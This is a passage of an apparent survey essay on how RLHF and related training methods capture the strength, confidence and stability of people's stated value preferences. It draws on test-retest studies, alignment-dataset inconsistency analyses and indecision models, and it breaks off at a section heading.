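# Modelling How Strongly and How Surely People Hold Their Stated Values

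## What one stated preference leaves out

A value preference is a person's ranking of one value above another, such as honesty above kindness, or of one outcome above another when choosing between them means trading off values. AI developers use these rankings to train language models. A model trained only on internet text can continue a sentence, but that training doesn't favour candid answers over flattering ones. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

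A stated preference is the answer a person gives when asked, while a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from behaviour. The two often differ, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, connects the problem to older research on the gap between attitudes and behaviour. Neither automatically shows what a person values, because circumstances can push people to act against their values, and people can also say what sounds good. Training data usually records a stated preference only as "A" or "B", not how much better the person thought A was, how sure she was, or whether she would pick A again tomorrow.

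### Values, outcomes and answers

The most abstract question a researcher can ask is which of two named values, such as privacy and safety, comes first when they conflict. The answer is hard to act on because so much depends on whose privacy is at stake and what the danger is.

Questions about outcomes supply detail that a single stated preference leaves out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedoms. Anyone who makes this choice ranks freedom against security, but only in these amounts.

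Most training data are one step further removed from people's values, because they record a choice between two AI responses. Suppose a user asks whether the poem she wrote for her sister's wedding is any good. One response points out that the third verse is clumsy, while the other praises the feeling and doesn't mention the verse. A person who picks the first may have put honesty above kindness, or may simply have liked the shorter answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists length and formatting habits among the known biases in such data. Standard training does not try to infer the value behind a choice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises the usual practice for treating all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a surface taste. Annotators for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF,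 considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and training then reduced their feedback to a single score.

### Utility functions

Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives every option a number so that A's number is higher than B's exactly when the person prefers A to B. For a finite list of options, such a function exists if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or ranks them equal. They are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who puts honesty above kindness, kindness above loyalty and loyalty above honesty does not have transitive preferences. No utility function can represent them, because honesty's number would have to be higher than itself.

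Completeness is the more doubtful condition where values are concerned. A utility function gives each option a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. It therefore cannot represent a pair of options where neither is better and they are not equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the migration choice can be like this. Adding a month's wages to one option would settle the choice if the two were tied, but if they are incomparable, the person still cannot say which is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) as evidence that incomplete preferences occur, and Li reports that about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. The participants were choosing under uncertainty, though, not answering questions about moral values.

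The numbers in a utility function may show only the order of a person's preferences. If they are ordinal, the scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 100, 2, 1 describe the same ranking. If they are cardinal, the sizes of the gaps also have meaning. This matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person ranks A over B over C, and a system acting for her must choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. The two choices have the same expected score if A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1, but the coin toss has a much higher one if they score 100, 2 and 1. The ranking alone cannot determine which to choose, however many options it covers. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover the gaps from a person's choices among gambles.

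### From a comparison to a trained model

RLHF instead gets its gaps from how often people choose one thing over another. It starts with a model that developers have already trained to answer questions.

In each comparison, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks one. Some early projects also asked how much better the chosen answer was. Anthropic, for example, used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". But as Lambert notes, the developers reduced these answers to a binary signal before training on them, which discarded the information about strength.

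Next, developers train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. To train it they need a rule that connects numbers to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that a person picks A. P is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A leads by 1, and about 0.95 when A leads by 3. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss −ln P(chosen over rejected), averaged over all the pairs.

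The last stage is fine-tuning, in which the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to what people judged. The datasets were small at first. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for fine-tuning.

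Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the fine-tuning step: for any given reward, mathematicians can write down the best possible fine-tuned model. Rafailov and colleagues turned that formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

reward(y) = β · ln(p(y) / q(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

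The letter y stands for an answer, p(y) for the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it, q(y) for the same probability before fine-tuning, and β for the weight of the penalty on drifting. The formula's last term is hard to compute, but it cancels because it is the same for both answers to a prompt and Bradley–Terry uses only differences. This leaves a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

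DPO is simpler to run, but it still relies on the Bradley–Terry model and learns only from which option the person preferred. It gives an update more weight when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round, but that weight doesn't depend on how much the person cared. Lambert lists among DPO's weaknesses that it treats all pairs in the data equally, although richer labels exist.

As of 2026, preference training is one of several training stages. Developers use more and more computation for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and AI judges make some of the comparisons that people used to make. But no program can check whether kindness should take priority over honesty, so developers have to rely almost entirely on human judgements, or imitations of them, for such questions.

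### One respondent, asked ten times

Take an invented respondent who answers two questions about how an AI assistant should behave. Should honesty or kindness come first when they conflict? And should privacy or safety? A researcher puts each question to her ten times, far enough apart that she does not just remember her last reply. She picks honesty 9 times and privacy 6 times. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the score gap that fits a choice frequency p gives

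s(A) − s(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for honesty over kindness and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for privacy over safety, so the first gap is more than five times the second.

Now suppose the researcher asks each question only once. If these frequencies are the respondent's true rates and her two answers are independent, the chance that she picks both honesty and privacy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. So more often than not, the data will show one win for each value, with no difference between the two.

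No finite gap between the scores minimises the loss on a single win. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are level, 0.11 at a gap of 2.20 and 0.01 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Other people's answers to similar pairs, and the usual practice of going through the data only once, keep the gap from growing without limit. The gap that a reward model ends up with for honesty over kindness therefore depends very little on the fact that this woman chooses honesty nine times out of ten. If all ten of her answers are in the data, the average loss on them is lowest at a gap of 2.20, because the loss on her one choice of kindness rises as the gap grows.

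Ten answers per question are also a small sample. Someone with no preference who tossed a fair coin each time would pick privacy at least six times in about 38% of such runs, and honesty at least nine times in about 1%. The respondent never compared honesty with privacy, so we can't use the scores to rank the two.

### Strength, confidence and stability

Strength is how much better the person thinks one option is than the other. Confidence is how sure she is that the preference she states is hers. Stability is how often she gives the same answer when asked the same question again. A person can be high on one of these and low on another, but they tend to go together, so it is easy to measure one and call it another.

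Suppose a man would rather have an assistant tell him plainly that his cover letter is dull than soften the news. He gives that answer every time and has no doubt about it, but he would give up the plain version to save five minutes. His preference is weak, yet a Bradley–Terry model would fit an enormous gap between the two options' scores because he always chooses the same way.

A woman considers whether hospitals should pool patient records to catch epidemics early, and feels privacy matters far more than safety. But she has never thought about the question before, and suspects she is repeating something her father used to say. She has a strong preference and little confidence in it.

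Another person answers "safety" on Monday, after news of an attack, and "privacy" on Thursday, after news of a data leak, and is completely convinced both times. This person's preference isn't stable, and people do change their answers like this.

The confusion also appears in the mathematics of a close relative of Bradley–Terry that machine-learning researchers call Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability of a choice depends on the utility gap multiplied by a "rationality parameter", which runs from zero, for someone who chooses at random, to infinity, for someone who always picks what she values more. (This parameter is also written β, but it is not the β of DPO.) Choice frequencies determine only the product of the two, so the 2.20 from the respondent's ten answers could equally come from a careful person who mildly prefers honesty (a gap of 0.55 and a parameter of 4) or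 an erratic person who cares about honesty a great deal (a gap of 4.4 and a parameter of 0.5).

A forced choice, which allows only "A" or "B", makes this problem worse. Someone who finds privacy and safety incomparable has to pick one anyway, and so does someone with no opinion, whose answer survey researchers call a non-attitude. If asked repeatedly, either person could easily split their answers six to four.

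### Preferences as evidence about values

Researchers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, have mostly not addressed what values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment, scoring each against a list of questions. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% relied on maximising utility in some form.

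These figures need some care. The reviewers started from four well-known papers, all close to RLHF, and collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, so the sample will naturally be full of preferences. Pairs of readers agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable, but 75% of the time on whether it defines them, which is only a little better than chance given how lopsided the answers were. It is probably safe to say that most of the papers do not define values, but the exact figure of 79% is unreliable. The limits are stated openly in some of the papers. The InstructGPT paper, which Smart and colleagues quote, describes its target as the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

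Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong foundation. They point out that a preference only orders two options, and that people construct it from reasons. Those reasons involve "thick" concepts such as honesty or health, which describe a thing and judge it at once. On their account, a person first evaluates the options under each value separately, then weighs those evaluations against each other as far as she can, and only then decides. A dataset of choices records only the decision, not the evaluations and weighing that led to it.

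This missing information matters in practice when a system has to handle a new situation. In the wedding poem example, two people might both pick the candid response, one because the poet still has time to fix the third verse, and the other because they think it wrong to mislead anybody about anything. If the wedding was last week, only the second person's reason still applies, but a system that learned only from their clicks has no basis for telling them apart.

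One reply is that we can learn from preferences without thinking they are basic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. They write that preferences serve as data from which machines can learn an approximation of standards such as harmlessness, and they accept a single reward score for narrow jobs like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. But they reject making preferences the target, above all for a general assistant that works across many parts of someone's life.

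That seems right, and it makes the bare "A" or "B" harder to defend. A careful reader would first want to know how good the evidence is, but the label looks the same whether the respondent leans nine to one or six to four.

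## How steady stated values are when people are asked again

The simplest way to find out whether a respondent leans nine to one or six to four is to ask her the same question again. Survey researchers call this a test-retest check, and its results have troubled them since the 1960s.

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them changed sides between interviews. If people had been changing their minds gradually, answers four years apart should have matched much less well than answers two years apart, but they matched about equally badly. Converse concluded that on some issues a minority held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered more or less at random. The term "non-attitudes" originally referred to these random answers. Other political scientists replied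 that people with perfectly steady opinions would produce the same pattern if the questions were vague enough.

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered another explanation in 1995, arguing that people often have no ready-made preference, so they build one while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, someone may choose gamble A over gamble B, yet put a higher price on B. People also choose differently when they read "90% survival" than when they read "10% mortality". Someone who answers this way may well repeat her answer if the question comes back in the same form, because she is not answering at random. To detect the question's influence, a researcher has to change the wording while keeping the meaning, which is called a framing check.

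To find out how many people a change of wording sways, a study needs to show both wordings to the same people. Suppose 60% of one group choose privacy over safety under one wording, and 50% of another group do so under a second. The wording may have swayed only 10% of people, or it may have moved 40% towards safety and 30% towards privacy. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore showed both versions to the same participants, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

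### The same kidney patients, up to ten times

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to five sessions, about two days apart, with 60 comparisons in each. Eight features described each patient, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

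The six repeated comparisons differed in how many trade-offs they contained. In one of the easier ones, patient A would gain 15 years of life and B only 10, but B was ahead on the other seven features. In one of the harder ones, each patient was ahead on four features. A had waited longer, could work more hours afterwards, had no criminal record and was of normal weight. B had more children, would gain more years, did not drink and was less likely to reject the organ.

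On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and answers were less stable on comparisons with more trade-offs. The measure counts departures from whichever answer a person gave more often, so it cannot go above 50%, and someone answering by tossing a fair coin would average about 34% over six answers and 38% over ten. An average of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect steadiness to coin-tossing. The invented respondent from the last section departs from her usual answer 10% of the time on honesty against kindness, which is unremarkable, and 40% of the time on privacy against safety, which is no steadier than coin-tossing.

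Keswani and colleagues also checked whether answers were less stable when the choice was close. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers on the comparisons that were not repeated, which gave each feature a weight. They then used the weights to calculate the score gap between the two patients in each repeated comparison. Stability was about 4 percentage points lower when the gap was smaller by 1. People who relied on more features also gave less stable answers, and so did people who took longer to answer, though to a lesser degree.

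This is roughly what the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and it gives some support to reading strength from frequency. However, as in Boltzmann rationality, erratic answers shrink all of a person's weights, and therefore her gaps. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with some of the same researchers, avoided this problem by rescaling each participant's weights to the same overall size. It still found a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability on contested comparisons.

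The main experiment in that earlier study had 52 usable participants and ran for up to ten sessions over two weeks. On three comparisons where almost everyone agreed, people repeated their own answer more than 99% of the time. On three contested ones, they did so 86% to 88% of the time, with individuals ranging from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. People also change their answers on moral questions that don't involve kidneys. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people three times, about a week apart, to judge acts in dilemmas where sacrificing some people saves others. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8% to 20% of them switched sides.

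Changed answers to six questions might be slips around a fixed way of deciding, or the way of deciding might itself have moved. To tell these apart, Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session and measured how often the models agreed about new pairs of patients. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though only slightly (a correlation of −0.12). They then divided participants at the median on both measures, which produced four groups:

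- 147 people had steady answers and steady models. They used few features, and relied more and more on their favourite one as the sessions went on.
- 49 had steady answers but shifting models. They also simplified over time, from a more complicated start.
- 55 had unsteady answers but steady models. They used many features throughout.
- 153 were unsteady on both counts. They used the most features, and changed the weight they gave each one from session to session.

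The sizes of these groups show that the two kinds of unsteadiness usually go together. Because the cut-offs are medians, the sizes do not measure how many people are unsteady in absolute terms.

Models also predicted some groups better than others. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both counts than for people who were steady on both. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict answers that vary for no reason. But in three of the four tests, errors for the unsteadiest group also grew with the number of questions since training, which constant random noise would not produce.

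Boerstler and colleagues found that models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. This small gap understates how much more people resemble themselves than each other, because the same-person models used only one session each and so were noisier than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. When the researchers simulated somebody who followed one fixed rule perfectly, the single-session models still agreed only 89% of the time. Roughly half of the 20% disagreement between a real person's sessions would therefore be expected even from a perfectly consistent person, because each model was based on only sixty answers.

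These participants were laypeople making decisions about imaginary patients over days, not years. Only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed every attention check in the larger study completed three or more valid sessions, and those who did may well have been more careful than the rest. An AI developer's annotators could be less steady than these participants.

### A change of mind or noise

The order of repeated answers contains information that a total of six out of ten leaves out. Suppose the respondent, asked ten times about privacy and safety, chose safety the first four times and privacy the next six. Only 2 of the 210 possible orders of four and six have a single switch, so a random order would rarely produce this pattern, and it looks as though something changed. If the answers had switched back and forth, noise would be the natural explanation.

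The ten answers still do not show whether a developer should respect the change. The respondent might have read about a data leak and thought hard about it, or she might have got bored and started picking the option that mentions privacy because it takes less effort. Both would produce the same answers. Alternating answers are ambiguous too, because they can come from someone who finds the options incomparable.

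Keswani and colleagues found this problem in their steadiest group. Those participants used fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean that practice had taught them what they cared about, or that they were tired. If they had learned from practice, a system should learn from their later answers. If they were tired, it should give more weight to the earlier ones, when they were still considering all the information. The researchers concluded that an individual's choices alone, even over several sessions, cannot show which explanation is right.

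Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgements about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to each of two standard questionnaires on morality. When judgements did change, he could not easily explain it by people changing their minds in light of reasons. This is some evidence against treating the latest answer as the most considered one by default.

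Asking people for their reasons helps, but their accounts aren't fully reliable either. In the kidney study, people with steady answers tended to say they had considered more features than their choices showed they had used.

### Ratings in two alignment datasets

Unlike the kidney studies, datasets for training AI systems are usually not designed to measure steadiness, and the same person rarely judges the same output twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in two datasets that allow it, and they argue that much of what developers train on is not a preference at all.

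*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) surveyed 1,500 people about themselves, and most of them then rated chatbot replies. An anonymous identifier links each rating to the person who gave it. In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, then computed how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical prompts. They compared pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

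Neither figure is very reliable. In a robustness check in the same paper, the researchers found 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same threshold, of which 55% were inconsistent. PRISM participants rated several models' replies to the same opening prompt, so pairs matched on the prompt alone will include good and bad replies that deserved different scores. Even among the 136 pairs, the two replies differed in about half the cases. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts that passed the 0.7 threshold were not equivalent. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 online and the other asked about 14- to 16-year-olds. In a later analysis, the researchers counted 106 large differences on such pairs as correct because the rater gave the worse prompt the higher score.

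The stricter comparisons are more informative. In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model, and their ratings differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these pairs into four types of response.

| Type of response | What the rater is doing | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no opinion, and answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
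| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the task, or does not read the reply | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | Holds a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

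They recommend that developers drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the question where people construct their preferences, repair the task where it confuses people, and train on what is left.

The types are useful, but the counts are much less so. Nobody interviewed the raters. The researchers classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. One person can also account for several of the 44 cases, since three ratings of the same greeting make three conflicting pairs. Only four cases touched on contested values, of which three were classed as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The PRISM cases therefore show people giving arbitrary scores to greetings, but are very weak evidence of how often they do so when values are at stake.

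PluriHarms also includes three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged to be equivalent. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In one pair, both prompts asked for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, in slightly different technical terms. About a quarter of raters gave these two prompts ratings more than 30 points apart, and one person rated the first 100 and the second 0. The two prompts arguably differ in meaning, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdowns, but that hardly explains a 100-point gap.

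Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency systematically lowers harm ratings. Raters who were more consistent than the median gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the others. If they are right, inconsistent raters make an AI system more permissive.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured consistency differently. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance in equally sized random sets of that person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person rates the prompts in a theme alike. But Li and colleagues wrote versions of their prompts at eleven levels of harm, from innocent to appalling, so a careful person who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one will have a higher ratio than someone who rates everything about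 privacy at 90. The 13-point difference may partly reflect whether people draw distinctions within a topic or condemn the whole topic.

In the paper's detailed results, removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 11% of prompts, not the 18.6% the paper claims. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11, which may include some of the same prompts. The 18.6% may come from adding these two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. A fair test would also need a comparison with a random half of the raters, because Li and colleagues filled their dataset with borderline prompts, where changing a few raters can easily change the verdict.

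### Inattention, averaging and better noise models

Carelessness would be a reason to discount these inconsistencies, and some raters were certainly careless, probably including the one who gave 47 to a reply that repeated the question. But carelessness does not fit the kidney studies well. The same people who wavered on contested comparisons were almost perfectly consistent on clear ones. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one comparison. When participants had to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. This looks like hesitation over a hard choice. The attention checks are weaker evidence of care because they were very easy. In each, one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney.

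Averaging over many raters cancels out some errors, but not all of them. On a pair of equivalent PluriHarms prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, yet the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would not have removed that 15-point gap, because the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction. A developer who had used only one of the two wordings could not have noticed the gap.

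Averaging also makes preferences look weaker, even when it doesn't change which value wins. Suppose 80 people choose honesty over kindness 75% of the time, and 20 others choose at random. Together they choose honesty 70% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. Honesty still wins, but a system that had to weigh it against something else would give it too little weight. Averaging over a crowd also doesn't help an assistant that is supposed to follow one person's values.

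The best reply is that existing statistical models can already handle this, since a Bradley–Terry model can include a separate noise level for each rater or question and a term for the effect of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but argue that their four types need different treatment, not just different noise levels. They also found that age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of a rater's inconsistency, and that inconsistency varied more between themes than between people. If so, a noise level for each rater would miss most of the variation, although this result relies on the same doubtful ratio as the 13-point difference.

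One answer per person per question is not enough data for a model to learn all of these effects, though the sceptic is probably right that a sufficiently rich model could represent them. This is a reason to collect repeated answers and then model them.

We also don't yet know how much this matters for a finished AI system. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on their filtered data, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting raters would improve one. They agree that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

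### Building repeats into a dataset

A basic test-retest check is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. If a project's 10,000 judgements cost $0.50 each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to the original $5,000.

They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, which is enough to find someone who is answering at random but not to rank the other raters. If a person changes her answer on 20% of items, a check with 15 repeats has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The check also can't show which of her preferences are firm, because each item comes up only twice. To find that out, a developer has to ask a few important questions many times, as the kidney researchers did, or pool many people's repeats to find the questions that nobody answers consistently.

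Framing checks are inexpensive, but they take careful thought because someone has to write two versions of a question that differ only in wording. For example, a researcher could ask someone whether an assistant should put honesty before kindness, and a few days later ask whether kindness should give way to honesty when the two conflict. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not work as a pair, because the second adds a requirement. Showing each version to different people can reveal whether the wording shifts the average answer, but researchers have to show both versions to the same people to find out how many of them change their answers.

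An answer can pass both checks without being a good one. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", each will answer consistently. Their ratings will look like a firm disagreement about values, even though they were answering different questions.

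## Finding out why someone is unsure

The invented respondent who picked privacy over safety six times out of ten is unsure, but her answers do not show why. Suppose she is asked whether an AI assistant should keep a message private or alert someone when the message suggests that its sender may hurt somebody. She might split her answers six to four because she doesn't know how often such messages turn out to be serious. A researcher can then give her the figure and ask again. She might also split them that way because the two outcomes seem equally good to her. In that case no figure will help, and the assistant may as well do either.

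"Unsure" can mean at least eight things:

- A near tie: the two outcomes seem about equally good to her, and any small advantage would settle the choice.
- A conflict between values: one outcome is better for privacy and the other for safety, and she has trouble weighing them.
- Incomparability: she has weighed them and finds neither better, yet they are not equally good.
- Two bad or two good options: she can't accept either outcome, or likes both so much that she hates to give one up.
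- Reluctance to take responsibility: she leans one way but does not want to be the person who decides.
- Ignorance of the facts: she doesn't know how dangerous such messages usually are.
- Uncertainty about her own values: she knows the facts, but not how much privacy matters to her.
- No opinion: her answer is a non-attitude.

A person can be in several of these conditions at once, and one can lead to another. For example, conflict between values often ends in incomparability, though someone can feel torn for an hour and then form a clear preference.

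### When people can flip a coin

Researchers who model preferences usually assume that undecided people see the options as roughly equal. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with choices between two invented kidney patients, like those in the repeated sessions. All participants answered the same 15 questions, which gave each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", while the other 60 people had to pick a patient.

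The two groups favoured the same patient on every question. People who could flip a coin cast 581 votes for the favoured patients, 74 for the others and 275 for a coin flip. People who had to choose cast 751 votes (83%) for the favoured patients and 149 for the others.

An analyst who has only the first group's answers might try to recover that 83% in two ways. One is to drop the coin flips, which gives the favoured patients 581 of 655 votes, or 89%. This is too high because it assumes that undecided people, when pressed, split the same way as everyone else. The other is to count each flip as half a vote for each patient, which gives 718.5 of 930, or 77%. This is too low because it assumes that undecided people pick at random when pressed. The 275 coin flips would have to split about 71 to 29 towards the favoured patients to reproduce the 83%, so the undecided people seem to have leaned the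 same way as the others, but less strongly.

McElfresh and colleagues rejected both rules at the 1% significance level. But their tests treat each person's 15 answers as independent, so the evidence is weaker than that level suggests, especially the evidence against dropping the flips, where the gap is only about five percentage points.

Individual questions show that no other fixed rule would work either. On one question, the group allowed to flip a coin voted 22 to 5 with 35 flips, while the group that had to choose voted 54 to 6. Assuming the groups were alike, nearly all of the 35 coin-flippers would have chosen the favoured patient if they had to choose. On another question, the first group voted 37 to 0 with 25 flips and the second voted 51 to 9. Under the same assumption, only about 63% of those coin-flippers would have chosen the favoured patient.

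The researchers concluded that people flip coins between options they do not see as equal. That seems right, but the difference they see may be small. In one example, two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, while most of those who could flip a coin did so. Those who flipped may have noticed the difference and thought it too trivial to decide who lives. A system trained on the forced answers would learn a firm rule against the heavier drinker that most people did not want to apply.

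### Five formulas for indecision

McElfresh and colleagues then turned several explanations of indecision into formulas. They drew on psychological research showing, for example, that people hesitate when each option is better in some respect, and that shoppers put off buying when no product is good enough. In each formula, a person gives option i a utility u(i), and has a threshold λ that affects how readily she flips a coin. Each of the three possible answers gets a score S, and the probability of an answer is

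P(answer) = e^(S of that answer) / (sum of e^S over all three answers)

This extends the Bradley–Terry model from two answers to three. The five formulas differ only in their scores.

| She flips a coin when | Score for choosing i over j | Score for the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| The difference in utility is small | u(i) − u(j) | λ |
| The difference in utility is large | u(i) − u(j) | 2 × (size of the difference) − λ |
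| Both options are bad | u(i) | λ |
| Both options are good | u(i) | 2 × (the lower utility) − λ |
| Neither option is better on every feature | The difference in utility on the feature where i compares worst with j | λ |

The score for choosing j uses the same formula with i and j swapped. For people who have to choose a patient, the researchers assumed that someone who would have flipped a coin either draws again from the same probabilities until she gets a patient, or picks a patient at random.

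The respondent's forced answers split six to four on privacy against safety and nine to one on honesty against kindness. If she always draws again, the small-difference formula fits these answers with utility gaps of 0.20 and 1.10. These are half the Bradley–Terry gaps, because the formula adds the gap to one option's score and subtracts it from the other's. With a threshold of 1, she would flip a coin 57% of the time on privacy against safety and 45% on honesty against kindness. With a lower threshold, she would flip less often on both. Her forced answers are the same at any threshold, so we can't tell from them how often she would rather not choose.

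The formula for two good options is stricter than its description. Without random noise, a coin flip scores highest only if the worse option exceeds the threshold by more than the gap between the two options. So a person who fits this formula flips when the options are both good and fairly close.

### No single formula fits everyone

In the second study, 132 people who passed the attention checks each answered 40 questions about randomly generated patients, with the option to flip a coin. McElfresh and colleagues set aside the 26 who never flipped. They fitted each formula to half of a person's answers and checked how well it predicted the other half. They also tried a standard Bradley–Terry-type model, random guessing and a small neural network.

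The neural network predicted best for 30 of the 106 remaining people, the small-difference formula for 29, and the formula for two good options for 22. The large-difference formula, which the researchers included mainly for completeness, was best for 11, and the formula for two bad options for 8. The standard model was best for 5 people, random guessing for 1, and the conflict formula for none.

These counts are good evidence against using one formula for everybody, but poor evidence of why any particular person flips coins. The researchers tested each formula on only 20 answers per person. They scored it by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answers. Guessing evenly among the three answers scores −1.10, and a perfect prediction scores 0. The median score was −0.83 for two good options, −0.85 for a small difference, −0.88 for two bad options and −0.90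 for the standard model. With so few answers and such small margins, chance could easily decide which formula scores best for one person.

The conflict formula failed, but that doesn't show that conflict is rare. The formula scores each patient only by the feature on which that patient compares worst, so it would be bad at predicting which patient people choose even if conflict were the reason for every coin flip.

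Another 132 people answered the same questions without the coin. Here the two difference formulas beat the standard model, with a median of −0.47 against −0.55, and McElfresh and colleagues took this as a sign that the formulas describe people's decisions more accurately. But the advantage could also arise because the researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1. Without the coin, both difference formulas are close to a Bradley–Terry model with every gap doubled. The standard model could normally match that by doubling its own weights, but the limit restricts this. The formulas for two good and two bad options, which don't double the gap, scored −0.55 and −0.56, about the same as the standard model. We can therefore probably learn little from the forced answers about why people would have hesitated, and researchers have to let people express indecision to study it.

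### Reasons people give aloud

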